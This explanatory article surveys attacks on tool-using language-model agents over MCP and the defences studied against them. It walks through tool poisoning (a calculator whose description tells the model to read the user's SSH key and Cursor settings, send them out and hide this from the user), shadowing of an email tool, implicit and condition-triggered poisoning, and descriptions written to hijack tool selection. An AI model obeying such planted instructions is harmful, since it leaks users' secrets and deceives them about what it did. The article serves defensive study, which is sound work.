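# Security of tool-using language models: poisoned documentation, malicious tools and backdoored agents

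## How a language model uses tools, and whom it has to trust

A large language model takes in text and produces text, so on its own it cannot check a calendar, send a message or look up today's share price. Developers therefore connect it to outside software, such as a search engine or an email service, and train or prompt it to choose among these tools and call them. Researchers call this tool learning. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, calling a tool and reading the result until it finishes the task.

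The security problem arises because other people write the tools, their descriptions, much of the data the tools return, and most of the text the model was trained on. An attacker who gains control of any of these can change what the agent does, often while it has access to the user's files and mailbox.

### One request through the loop

A user might ask an assistant to move Thursday's meeting with Priya to Friday at ten and email her the new time. The application has a calendar tool and an email tool, each from a different developer.

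Before the user types anything, the application loads the tool documentation. For the email tool it might look like this:

```
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "description": "Send an email from the user's account.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "to":   { "type": "string", "description": "Recipient's address" },
      "body": { "type": "string", "description": "Text of the message" }
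    },
    "required": ["to", "body"]
  }
}
```

The application copies this description into the model's context, the text that the model reads before it produces anything. *TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on generating trustworthy tool descriptions, specifies that it goes into the system prompt, where a developer also puts the application's own rules. The model therefore reads a stranger's description of a tool alongside instructions that it has good reason to follow.

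An application with hundreds of tools may not have room to give the model every description. It can then use a retriever, which is search software that compares the request with the stored descriptions and passes the closest few to the model. The model receives no information about the other tools.

The model now decides whether it needs a tool, picks the calendar, and writes a structured request containing the tool's name and its arguments (which event, which new time). The request is only text, so the application has to parse it and run the calendar software. The application then adds the result to the context, which is that the event is now on Friday at ten. The model reads the result and writes a second request, for `send_email`, with Priya's address and a sentence about the change. The application runs this request and returns "Sent", and the model tells the user that the job is done.

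The model sees the user's request, the documentation, its own earlier calls and the text the tools returned, but it never sees the tools' code. Ye and colleagues note that the code stays on the application's side and that the model relies entirely on descriptions when it selects a tool. If the email software also forwards a copy of every message to a stranger, the model still sees the same result, "Sent".

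Qin, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Tool Learning with Foundation Models*, an early survey of the field, wrote this loop as a probability. Let q be the user's request, xₜ the feedback at step t (tool results, plus anything the user adds), Hₜ the history of earlier feedback and actions, and aₜ the next action. A model with weights θ then draws its action from

p_θ(aₜ | xₜ, Hₜ, q) = Σᵢ p_θ(aₜ | Tᵢ, xₜ, Hₜ, q) × p_θ(Tᵢ | xₜ, Hₜ, q)

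where the sum runs over the available tools Tᵢ. The last factor is the choice of tool, and the factor before it is the choice of what to do with that tool. The formula is handy for thinking about attacks because so few of its terms belong to the user, who supplies q and an occasional piece of feedback. Tool developers supply the Tᵢ. Whoever produces the results supplies most of xₜ, and training supplies θ. Since Hₜ keeps all earlier feedback, a hostile sentence that arrives at the second step is still among the inputs at the twentieth, unless the application trims its history.

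### MCP and skills

In 2023 Qin and colleagues tested eighteen tools, all of which they had integrated themselves. Agents now draw on a public supply. Much of it runs over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which an outside program offers tools to an agent. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024, and about a year later one marketplace listed more than 18,000 such programs, according to Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's announcement of its July release, put downloads of its main development kits at close to half a billion a month. (Downloads are not users, since automated builds fetch the same package again and again.)

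MCP has three roles. The host is the application the user interacts with, the server is the outside program that offers tools, and the client is the component of the host that maintains a connection to a server. Model Context Protocol's specification page *Tools* (2026) defines two messages that matter for what follows. The client sends `tools/list` to request the available tools, and the server returns their names, descriptions and input schemas like the one above. The client sends `tools/call` with a tool's name and arguments, and the server runs its own code and returns content.

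The list of tools may change, and a server should notify clients that have subscribed to changes. Tool names have to be distinct only within a single server, so two servers can each offer a tool named `search`. A tool's description is free text. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, note that the protocol does not limit the description's length or content, and that agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build agents, insert it word for word into the model's context. A host that connects to several servers puts all their descriptions into the same context. The calendar developer's text can therefore mention the email tool, and the model will read that text while deciding how to use that tool.

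Most of the safeguards in the Model Context Protocol are recommendations. A human should be able to deny a call, and clients should show the user a tool's inputs before sending them and validate results before the model reads them. The protocol's requirements apply mostly to servers, which must validate inputs and sanitise outputs, and a malicious server will ignore them. Clients must treat a tool's annotations (optional notes about its behaviour) as untrusted unless the server is trusted. But as Huang and colleagues point out, the specification does not require clients to validate the metadata that servers provide, including the tool descriptions on which the model bases its choice.

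A skill is a package of written instructions, often with code, that an agent loads to perform a kind of task. ClawHub's *MCP Best Practices*, an entry in a public registry, is a typical harmless one. It contains a sentence beginning "Use this skill whenever", a long list of occasions, a one-line install command and then several pages of advice on building MCP servers. A suspicious skill is harder to describe than a suspicious tool description, because an instruction looks out of place in a tool description but is normal in a skill.

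### The warning of 2023

Qin and colleagues gave security two paragraphs, under the heading "Adversaries". They expect a deployed tool-using model to meet attackers, like any other AI system. Because developers train the model on huge quantities of web text, it is exposed to data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data, and to backdoors, which are behaviours that stay hidden until a particular trigger appears. Attackers could also alter a tool's manual, or the tool itself, to mislead the model into wrong outcomes. Their example is a news service that an attacker has corrupted to give biased reports. They conclude that models must learn to use tools and also to "scrutinize, rectify, and secure them". Safety research at the time mostly looked at the model alone, and they argue that it would have to cover the tools as well to protect the entire system.

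The paper anticipated this risk, but its experiments measure whether models can use tools, and none includes an attacker. The harm in its example, a slanted answer, is also fairly mild, whereas Shaikh and Montaruli mainly measure exfiltration, which means sending private data somewhere its owner did not authorise.

An earlier passage of the same survey is in some tension with this. It counts robustness among the benefits of tools, arguing that small changes to an input can flip a model's prediction but may not affect a tool built for one purpose, so adding tools should reduce the risk of malicious attacks. The two claims can both hold, because the benefit depends on who wrote the tool. A calculator protects against a model's arithmetic slips, however strangely the user words the question, provided that it returns correct results. In 2023, the people running the experiments had usually connected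 the tools to the model themselves.

The loop also limits what a model can scrutinize. It can examine documentation and results, because both are in its context, but not code that it never receives. A backdoored model is also unreliable at inspecting anything that involves its own trigger. Ye and colleagues get around the first problem by running a separate process beforehand that reads a tool's source code and writes a new description from it. This requires the source code, which the operator of a remote server may not publish.

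### Indirect prompt injection and the attacker's positions

Suppose the assistant fetches an email from someone posing as Priya, and one sentence in it is addressed to the assistant instead of the user. The email tool works correctly and returns the message unchanged. The context now contains instructions from both the user and a stranger, all as ordinary text, and the model may follow the stranger's. In this attack, called indirect prompt injection, someone places instructions in material the model reads while working, so that it follows them instead of its user's. Shaikh and Montaruli credit Greshake and colleagues with formalising the attack by demonstrating that data an application retrieves can override the application's own instructions.

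Indirect prompt injection can come through a tool as well as through an email. Shaikh and Montaruli identify three fields through which MCP carries a server's text into the model's context: the tool's description, which the model reads while planning; its parameter descriptions, which the model reads while filling in arguments; and the tool's response. When the injected instructions are in the tool's documentation, the attack is called tool poisoning.

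Injection is only one possible attack, and the others available depend on which part of the system the attacker controls.

| What the attacker controls | Access it requires | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Tool documentation | Publishing a tool that the victim installs, or taking over one already in use | The model; client software that checks the text; a registry or user who reads all of it |
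| Tool code | The same; for a remote tool, control of the server that runs it | A reviewer with the source code; for a remote tool, perhaps only its operator. The model sees at most an odd result |
| Returned data | Control of the tool, or merely the ability to write something that an honest tool will fetch, such as an email | The model; a filter on results; the user, if the application displays the raw text |
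| Model weights or training data | Releasing a model that others adopt, access to the training process, or placing text where developers collect it | The developer who screens the data or tests the model; rarely the user |

One attacker can hold several of these positions. Someone who runs a malicious server holds the first three. Shaikh and Montaruli assume roughly this attacker, who can write tool descriptions and responses but cannot change the system prompt, the user's messages, the framework's code or the model's weights. An attacker with less access may only be able to send an email. That person cannot choose which tools the agent has, and succeeds only if the agent opens the message and has a tool worth misusing.

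The last column lists who could notice, but few of these parties look. Of the seven MCP clients Huang and colleagues tested, five did no static validation, which means they didn't check a tool's text before passing it to the model. Some clients show every argument in an approval window, but users have to scroll sideways to read long values, and people who approve calls all day stop reading them. Shaikh and Montaruli read the code of the frameworks they studied and found none that inspects descriptions. The model is therefore often the only reader of the full text, even though malicious text is written to deceive it.

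### What an attack success rate counts

Studies of these attacks usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the attacker's intended result. Each study uses its own definition of that result, and the definition can greatly affect the rate.

In Shaikh and Montaruli's data, the attack success rate depends on what counts as success. They ran 45 poisoned scenarios on 18 models in 12 software set-ups and obtained 9,215 verdicts, of which 2,113 (22.9%) counted as successful attacks. An attack counted if the agent issued a call aimed at the attacker's address or at the planted secret. Counting only the 742 cases in which a monitoring server also logged a network request would make the rate 8.1%. Counting only the 255 in which that request carried the secret would make it 2.8%, though I would not treat this smallest figure as the true one.

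In another 1,067 cases, the agent passed the attacker's address to a tool on the malicious server. The tool was a stub that recorded the call without sending anything, but a working tool could have completed the theft.

The same paper warns against comparing its 22.9% with the 72.8% from MCPTox, an earlier benchmark. The MCPTox figure is for the most susceptible model in that study and counts intended calls, whether or not anything ran. The 22.9% is an average over all models tested and counts only calls that were sent.

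An attack's success rate also depends on the number of tries. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. The study reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival, but the first figure came from picking the most promising of 392 responses to each prompt, and the second from a single response. If one try succeeds with probability p, then at least one of K independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K, so a 1% chance becomes about 98% after 392 tries. This matters for poisoned tools because a tool installed in thousands of clients gets thousands of tries.

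The measured success rate of an attack also depends on the judge, which is the person, rule or second model that decides whether the attack worked. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each truly fail half the time and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. Because the judge errs in different directions on the two systems, their measured failure rates average 60% and 46%. When the harm is a leak, a log of network requests avoids much of this error. A log doesn't help with Qin and colleagues' corrupted news service, where the only evidence of harm is a biased answer and a judge still has to decide whether it is biased.

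## Hostile instructions hidden in tool documentation

The best-known example of tool poisoning is a calculator. Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer published it in April 2025 in Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), which gave the attack its name. (Invariant Labs builds security software for agents, so it had a commercial interest in the problem.)

The calculator is an MCP tool named `add`, which takes two numbers and a piece of text named `sidenote`. The first line of its description states that the tool adds two numbers. Below that is a passage of instructions for the model, enclosed in tags that mark it as important. The instructions tell the model to first read two files on the user's computer and put their contents in `sidenote`. The stated reason is that the tool will not work otherwise. One file holds the settings of Cursor, a popular coding agent. The other holds the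 user's private SSH key, which works like a password for logging in to other machines. The instructions also tell the model to explain the mathematics of addition while it reads the files, and not to mention the files, since this might upset the user.

Invariant Labs ran the tool in Cursor. When the user asked for a sum, the model opened both files and then called `add` with the two numbers and the stolen text. Cursor sent this call, like any other, to the tool's server, which the attacker controls. The settings file is valuable too, because it typically stores the user's credentials for other MCP servers.

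Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the approval window showed a short summary of the tool, and even the expanded view did not show the full input and omitted the key. The function's code would not have alerted anyone either, since it returns the sum and leaves one parameter, the note, unused.

Invariant Labs demonstrated the attack with a prepared tool in one client and did not report a success rate. It expected the attack to work in any client that neither checks tool descriptions nor displays them properly.

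### Descriptions, parameter notes and names

The calculator tool's main description contains hostile text that later causes the model to read a file nobody asked it to read and to put private data in an argument.

Hostile instructions in tool documentation can look like ordinary description. *Semantic Attacks on Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weather tool with the phrase "include relevant user context for accuracy" in its description. A model that follows this wording may send personal details along with the name of a city.

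Attackers can also use fields other than the main description. In *Poison everywhere*, a post for the security company CyberArk, Kosman (2025) argued that earlier research had focused too narrowly on descriptions and that the entire schema is open to attack. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, lists attacks through parameter titles, default values, data types, the list of required parameters, and extra fields that the attacker invents. Poisoning these fields mostly affects the contents of a tool call.

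Even a parameter's name can carry a hostile instruction. In a Hacker News thread about CyberArk's post (Bogdanp, 2025), the programmer Simon Willison pointed out an addition tool whose description contains nothing suspicious, but which has a third parameter whose name refers to the contents of the user's SSH key. This tool would look safe in a client that shows the user only the description.

An attacker can also split hostile instructions across several tool descriptions, so a checker that reads one description at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate MCP attacks, mentions one such attack, ShareLock.

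### Changing how another server's tool is used

In a second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to two servers, a trusted one that offered an email tool and a malicious one that offered a calculator. The calculator's description contained a false technical notice that, because of a delivery problem, all emails had to go to a particular address (the attacker's), with the real recipient named in the body.

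The user then asked the agent to email a particular person, but the agent sent the message to the attacker. The changed address appeared only in the arguments of the call. Invariant Labs named this attack shadowing.

The malicious server's documentation puts a false rule about another server's tool into the model's context, and this rule changes a later call to that tool. The email server receives a valid request from an authorised user, while the malicious server may receive no call at all. On his weblog, Willison relates such attacks to the "confused deputy", the security term for a program that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none. A user could still catch this attack by reading the recipient's address before approving the message, if the client displays it.

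### Implicit poisoning, in which the poisoned tool is never called

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-ITP*, studied a related attack in which the agent calls a more powerful tool instead of the one the user's request needs. They named it implicit tool poisoning because the poisoned tool only has to be present in the context. In their example, a user asks the agent to read a file, but the poisoned tool's description leads the agent to call a trusted file-writing tool and alter the user's SSH key.

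The attacker in this study runs one server and cannot see the user's requests or the model's internals, but can look up which tools an honest server offers. The attacker then chooses one tool that users will often need and another that could do damage. Li and colleagues used an automated procedure to write the hostile descriptions and tested them on 548 cases from the MCPTox benchmark, which draws on 45 real MCP servers, with nine models in twelve settings. An attack succeeded if the agent called the damaging tool.

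The success rate ranged from 7.4% to 84.2%. In eight of the twelve settings, the automated descriptions beat MCPTox's handwritten ones by more than ten percentage points, but they made almost no difference on DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini-2.5-flash. The table gives results for some of the settings, as percentages of valid responses.

| Model | Called the damaging tool (success) | Called the tool the user needed | Called the poisoned tool itself |
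|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 84.2 | 9.3 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.4 | 14.8 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3-32b, reasoning on | 69.9 | 26.2 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-32b, reasoning off | 28.8 | 48.9 | 21.7 |
| Qwen3-235b, reasoning on | 45.3 | 51.5 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-235b, reasoning off | 16.5 | 29.8 | 53.7 |

All three Qwen3 models were far easier to mislead when they reasoned before acting. Li and colleagues also conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable, but the evidence for this is weaker. Qwen3-32b was more vulnerable than the smaller Qwen3-8b, but Qwen3-235b, the largest in the family, was less vulnerable than Qwen3-32b with or without reasoning. Li and colleagues also ran each setting only once, and GPT-3.5-turbo, the most vulnerable model, was already old in January 2026.

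The last column of the table needs careful reading because Li and colleagues count a call to the poisoned tool as a failed attack. Their attacker wants that tool to go unnoticed, but calling it is hardly safe for the user. The attack success rate against Qwen3-235b without reasoning is only 16.5%, yet the model called the attacker's tool in more than half of its responses.

A monitor that only watches the malicious server will miss this attack, since that server never receives a call. A scanner can still read the hostile text before the agent starts work, but the automated descriptions were also written to look harmless. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard flagged 0.3% of them when it ran on one model and 1.0% on another, while a second detector flagged 22.0% and 31.4%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that detection improves when a stronger model does the checking.

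### Poisoning that waits for a condition

A poisoned tool description stays in the context throughout a task, but its influence may not last. *SEAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a tool disguised as a translation utility. Its description included an instruction to call it whenever a certain piece of corrupted text appeared in a search result. The researchers placed that text at each possible point in a twenty-round task and ran each version twenty times.

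Most of the models Zhou and colleagues tested stopped responding to the corrupted text as the task went on. Qwen-2.5-7B ignored it from the start, and Qwen-2.5-72B responded in some early rounds before its response rate dropped to nearly zero. The researchers suspected that, as the context grows, the model stops mentioning the condition in its reasoning and so never acts on it. To check, they wrote the opening words of the model's reasoning to mention the corrupted text. Qwen-2.5-7B then called the malicious tool about nine times in ten.

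They define persistence by the attack's worst round. An attack is ε-persistent if

P(aₜ = T_m | Cₜ) ≥ ε for every round t in which the condition holds

where aₜ is the agent's action, T_m the malicious tool and Cₜ the context at that round. The definition suits an attacker who cannot know when the condition will first occur.

SEAL is an attempt to make poisoning persist by finding text that gets the model to mention the condition unprompted. It has two modes. In the pattern mode, the attacker publishes a tool advertised as repairing damaged text and plants a damaged passage where a legitimate tool will fetch it. In the contradiction mode, the attacker only needs to publish a tool advertised as resolving conflicting information, and the attack triggers when two results disagree. In both modes the agent calls the malicious tool, unlike in implicit poisoning. The behaviour resembles a backdoor,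 but the attacker does not change the model's weights.

Zhou and colleagues tested SEAL in seven realistic scenarios, and their percentages work out to 52 trigger positions in total. On Qwen-2.5-7B, ordinary poisoning succeeded at 4 positions and SEAL's pattern mode at 39. On Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary poisoning succeeded at 38 and SEAL at 47, so whether ordinary poisoning fades depends a good deal on the model. The pattern mode also worked on GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.5-Flash with text that the researchers had prepared on the two small models. All these tests count a success when the agent chose the malicious tool, whether or not any harm followed.

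### Why the model cannot ignore instructions in documentation

Honest tool documentation is full of instructions that a model needs to follow, so the model can't treat documentation purely as information. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examined 1,856 MCP tools and found that 77% of parameter descriptions contain operational constraints. A model that disregarded these constraints would make calls that fail.

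An agent could also make less safe calls when a tool's documentation is incomplete. Ye and colleagues describe a spreadsheet tool that blocks certain dangerous formulas, but its documentation left out this restriction. When a task involved one of these formulas, the agent called the tool, received an error, and then wrote the same formula into the sheet with a more general tool that lacks the check. Once the documentation included the restriction, the agent could decline the task before making any call.

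Instructions about other tools can also be legitimate. A booking tool might need a customer number that only a separate lookup tool can supply, and its developer would sensibly say so in the description. A shadowing attack takes the same form, a sentence in one tool's description about how to use another. To tell them apart, the model has to judge whether the extra step serves the user's request. This is easy when a tool for adding numbers requires an SSH key, but harder when a text-repair tool is presented as a fix for text that really is damaged.

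Shaikh and Montaruli propose that MCP should label descriptive text separately from executable instructions. This would help a client decide what to display or check. However, a malicious server would write its own labels, and the model would still need to follow genuine usage rules.

Developers can also train a model to resist injected instructions. SecAlign does this by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on selected examples. When Zhou and colleagues tested SEAL on a Llama model with SecAlign, the pattern mode lost only one of the 52 positions and the contradiction mode lost six. They suggest that the attack still works because it presents the malicious call as help with the user's task.

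### Checking the text before the model reads it

Screening tool descriptions takes few resources and catches crude attacks. When Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o inspect descriptions from several kinds of attack, it caught all five conventional injection methods and flagged no harmless tools, but it missed the SEAL attack every time in both modes. Shaikh and Montaruli found that simple pattern matching alone rejects fewer than half of their poisoned scenarios.

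Jamshidi and colleagues' system verifies that a tool's description has not changed, has a second model vet it, and applies further rules while the agent runs. Unsafe calls fell from as many as 36% of trials to 15%. These figures deserve some caution because the researchers built all the tools and hostile descriptions themselves, and they call one of their models "LLaMA-3.5", which does not match Meta's published releases.

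### Writing new documentation from the code

Ye and colleagues avoid the question of which descriptions are suspicious by replacing all of them. Their system, TRUSTDESC, works in three stages.

1. It finds the function that runs when the agent calls the tool, traces the other functions that this one uses, and removes code that the tool can never reach. One charting function, for instance, had options for grid lines, but the tool never used them. Without this step, even Claude-4.5-Sonnet wrote that the tool offered such options.
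2. A language model writes a description from the remaining code. Since an attacker could hide instructions in the code as well, TRUSTDESC first deletes all comments, shortens function and variable names to twenty characters and removes promotional words from them. The limit would cut the parameter name that Willison picked out just before the part that identifies the key.
3. An agent tests the new description by carrying out tasks based on its claims, and TRUSTDESC drops the claims that turn out to be false. In one case the draft stated that a tool adds a missing equals sign to formulas. The test produced an error, and the final description requires the user of the tool to supply the sign.

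A false notice about email delivery has no counterpart in a calculator's code, so it should not survive this process. Ye and colleagues collected seven publicly known attacks, including two poisoned `add` tools, and found none of the hostile or misleading wording in the new descriptions. They checked this by reading the text and did not run an agent against each attack. Seven is also a small number, and two of the seven involved only promotional wording. (The paper's term for this is "implicit" poisoning, which is not what Li and colleagues mean by it.)

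The generated descriptions work at least as well as the developers' originals. On 208 tasks with 52 tools, an agent succeeded 84.1% of the time with the originals and 87.7% with the full generated descriptions, averaged over the four models that wrote them. Half of the tasks were based on the generated descriptions, which may have raised the second figure slightly. Generating a description with Gemini-3-Flash cost 1.3 cents and took 26 seconds, and the client has to do this only once per tool. Using the full descriptions raised the cost of running tasks by 0.3% on average.

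Ye and colleagues also had a model act as an attacker, renaming functions and variables to make a tool more attractive to agents. Over fifteen rounds, agents picked the altered tool between 44.7% and 67.4% of the time, with no upward trend; 50% would mean no preference. This experiment doesn't show how well TRUSTDESC resists instructions hidden in the code.

Access to code is the larger limitation. Ye and colleagues dropped eight of the twenty servers they first sampled because these were remote or required paid accounts. TRUSTDESC also assumes that the code does nothing malicious. The calculator's code is harmless, but the tool could still leak data. A faithful description would remove the instruction to steal the key, but the unused `sidenote` parameter could remain, and the server would still receive whatever the model put there.

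### Tracing a call back to the text that caused it

*MindGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines the model's decision rather than the tool descriptions. As a language model generates each piece of text, it gives numerical weights, known as attention, to the earlier text in its context. Wang and colleagues noticed that when a poisoned description caused the model to call a different tool, the model gave that description unusually high attention.

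MindGuard steps in after the model has written a call and before the client runs it. It divides the context into the user's request, each tool's description and any earlier results. It discards words that attract attention regardless of their meaning, and adds up the squares of the attention values that link each part of the context to the call. Each tool that the model did not call then receives a score:

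α = w(uncalled tool) / [w(user's request) + w(called tool)]

Here w is the total for that part of the context. If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, MindGuard flags the call and identifies the uncalled tool as the source. It calculates separate scores for the chosen tool's name and for the arguments. In the shadowing attack, the choice of the email tool would look normal, but MindGuard would trace the recipient's address to the calculator.

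Wang and colleagues tested MindGuard on five small open models in seven settings, again with attacks from MCPTox, and it classified between 89.0% and 98.8% of calls correctly. However, high accuracy was easy to reach in most settings because attacks were rare. For Qwen3-8b without reasoning, the test had 744 normal calls and 68 poisoned ones, so a detector that flagged nothing would have been right 92% of the time.

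Average precision is more informative because it measures how well a detector ranks real attacks above normal calls. It was 94% to 99% when the normal calls came from contexts with no poisoned tool, and 82% to 98% when a poisoned description was present but had not affected the call. For the attacks it detected, MindGuard identified the poisoned tool at least 95% of the time.

The check took less than a second on a data-centre graphics processor and used no extra tokens, the units of text by which providers charge. But it requires the model's internal attention values, which are available to companies that run an open model and to the provider of a closed one. Customers who use a closed model over the internet generally don't have access to these values, so they have to rely on the provider to run the check.

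MindGuard also excludes direct calls to the poisoned tool, on the assumption that an ordinary permission system will stop them. In Invariant Labs' demonstration, requiring the user's approval did not stop such a call. MindGuard might have flagged the earlier step, when the model read the key file, but the model then sent the key out through a call to the poisoned calculator itself. SEAL likewise depends on the agent calling the malicious tool.

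The scoring rule can also block calls that honest developers intend. It treats strong influence from an uncalled tool as a sign of attack, and the booking tool that sends the model to a lookup tool first would have that kind of influence. Whoever sets the threshold has to decide how many of these legitimate calls to block.

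## Tool descriptions written to win selection

An attacker can publish a tool that does the same job as a legitimate one and word its description so that agents prefer it. A plain account of what the tool does, plus some praise, can be enough, even without any commands. A user who asks for a weather forecast still gets one, so they have little reason to wonder which tool supplied it.

### Retrieval, then choice

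Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, divide tool selection into retrieval and choice. The retriever uses an encoder, a small neural network that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. The retriever then scores how closely each tool document's list matches the request's, often using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. It passes the k best-scoring tool documents to the model, which picks one.

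The attacker has to succeed at both steps, and for requests that strangers will word in their own ways. In slightly simplified notation, Shi and colleagues look for the document d* that maximises

J(d*) = (1/m) Σᵢ 1[ M(qᵢ, S_k(qᵢ, D ∪ {d*})) = d* ]

Here d* is the name and description of the attacker's tool, D is the set of honest tool documents, and D ∪ {d*} is the library containing both. The requests q₁ to q_m are likely ways of asking for the same task. S_k(qᵢ, D ∪ {d*}) is the shortlist of the k documents most similar to request qᵢ, and M is the document the model picks from that shortlist. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. J is the share of likely requests for which the model picks the attacker's tool.

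Suppose a user asks whether it will rain in Leeds tomorrow, and the retriever shortlists three tools (k = 3). The similarity scores below are invented for illustration.

| Tool | Score with the attacker's first wording | Score with the attacker's second wording |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly Forecast | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| City Weather | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Rain Radar | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Climate History | 0.69 | 0.69 |
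| Attacker's tool | 0.66 | 0.79 |

With the first wording, the attacker's tool ranks fifth and misses the shortlist shown to the model. The attacker then rewrites the description around the questions people ask about the weather, which moves the tool up to second place and pushes Rain Radar, an honest tool, off the shortlist. The model now chooses among three tools that could all answer the question. If the attacker's description also promises the most dependable forecasts available and the other two are plain, the model may well pick the attacker's tool.

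Say the attacker tries five wordings of the request. If the tool makes the shortlist every time and the model picks it four times, J is 4/5, or 0.8. If the tool makes every shortlist but its plain description gets it picked only once, J is 0.2.

### Attacking a system the attacker cannot see

ToolHijacker, an attack by Shi and colleagues, is designed for an attacker who knows only the task to target, such as weather queries. The attacker can't see users' requests, the other tools, the retriever, the number of tools it returns (k) or the model, and can't send the system test questions. They therefore build a simulated version of the system, with invented requests, invented competing tools and a substitute model, and use it to refine the malicious tool's description before publishing it.

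The description has two parts. One states the tool's function in terms that match the rehearsal requests, so that the retriever shortlists the tool. The other persuades the model to choose it. Shi and colleagues tested the parts separately on one task with GPT-4o. With only the functional part, the retriever shortlisted the tool for every request, but the model chose it for only 5%. With only the persuasive part, the retriever shortlisted the tool for 65% of requests and the model chose it for 63%, so the model nearly always chose the tool when it was shortlisted. With both parts, the model chose it for 99% of requests.

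The full tests covered eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude-3.5-Sonnet, and two tool sets, MetaTool with 199 tools and ToolBench with 9,650. Without an attack, the models picked a correct tool for 87% to 100% of requests. With one malicious document in the library, they picked the malicious tool for 70% to 100%, depending on the model, the tool set and which of two methods generated the document. With the method that needs no access to a model's internals, GPT-4o picked the malicious tool for 96.4% of requests on MetaTool and 85.1% on ToolBench. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the models would have picked the same tool with an ordinary description. The closest figure is the 5% for the functional part alone.

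A description that simply told the model to output the tool's name did much worse, and GPT-4o chose the tool for 4.1% of requests on MetaTool. Shi and colleagues attribute such low rates to the retriever, which seldom shortlists descriptions that have little to do with the request.

In *SEEM*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) attack the same stage with small edits to a tool's text, such as synonyms and misspellings. Their attacker can query the selection system and see the results. On one test with similar tools, the edits raised the target's chance of ranking first in a keyword-based retriever from 10% to 71%, but raised the rate at which GPT-4o itself chose the target only from 22% to 30%.

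### An even contest between five tools

Commercial tool providers usually know more about their market than ToolHijacker's attacker does. *ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) assumes a provider who can see every competing tool, a sample of user requests and statistics on how often agents call each tool. The provider can change its own tool's name and description but not its parameters. A language model proposes a new name and description, measures how often the agent picks the tool, and tries again, for up to ten rounds. The paper compares this to A/B testing, in which companies try versions of a web page and keep the one that performs best.

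The experiment had ten tasks, with five suitable tools and 100 requests for each. The agent saw all five tools, so there was no retrieval step. Five equally good tools should each get about 20% of the requests, which serves as the baseline.

Sneh and colleagues also tested a few stock sentences that could be added to any tool's description. The sentences claimed that the tool was the most effective for its purpose, that the model should call it whenever possible, and that OpenAI and over 100,000 users trusted it. They took the idea from *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which found that editing a tool's description could make GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B use it more than ten times as often.

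As a defence, Sneh and colleagues had the agent's model rewrite every description in neutral language before choosing a tool. The table gives the rounded percentage of requests that the promoted tool won.

| Model | No attack | ToolTweak | ToolTweak, after rewriting | Fixed boast | Fixed boast, after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20 | 82 | 49 | 69 | 30 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 19 | 74 | 63 | 76 | 38 |
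| Grok 3 Mini | 20 | 51 | 33 | 89 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 19 | 49 | 30 | 56 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | 46 | 34 | 61 | 33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 34 | 27 | 38 | 20 |

The fixed boastful description beat the automated search on five of the six models, so an attacker needs very little skill, at least where nobody checks the text. The ToolTweak figures come from the best round for each tool, which probably makes them slightly too high.

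Rewriting helped in every case, but it worked better against the boast than against ToolTweak, perhaps because the defence rewrites only descriptions, while ToolTweak changes names too. Sneh and colleagues found that two tools received very different amounts of use when they were identical except that one name ended in "1" and the other in "2". When they let the attacker practise against the rewriting defence, the promoted tool's share rose again, to between 34% and 68%.

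### Descriptions that pass for ordinary ones

An attacker can also try to avoid detection by writing a description that looks like an honest developer's. In *Spoofing the Toolbox*, Dai, Sun and Tao (2026) start from the description of a specific legitimate tool and have a model revise it repeatedly, aiming to make a stand-in agent prefer the copy while keeping the text at least as fluent as the original. Like ToolHijacker's attacker, theirs has no access to the target system but can collect public tools to practise on.

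One of the honest descriptions in the study says that a tool creates relations between entities in a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. The attacker's version says much the same but adds language typical of ordinary marketing, calling the tool "a reliable option" and saying that it ensures precision.

Dai and colleagues tested single requests on MetaTool and on TSABench, their own collection of 144 real MCP tools. Four models not used in the optimisation picked the attacker's copy for an average of 82% of requests when they had ten tools to choose from, and 80% when they had twenty. The highest rate was 92.1%, for GPT-5 on TSABench. Without an attack, GPT-5 picked the honest tool for 91.1% of requests on that set, so the copy received nearly all of the requests that would have gone to the honest tool. Qwen3.8-27B, released in 2026, picked the copy about 75% of the time on both sets.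 On the third tool set, MCP-Atlas, where tasks take several calls, the rate was 80.1%.

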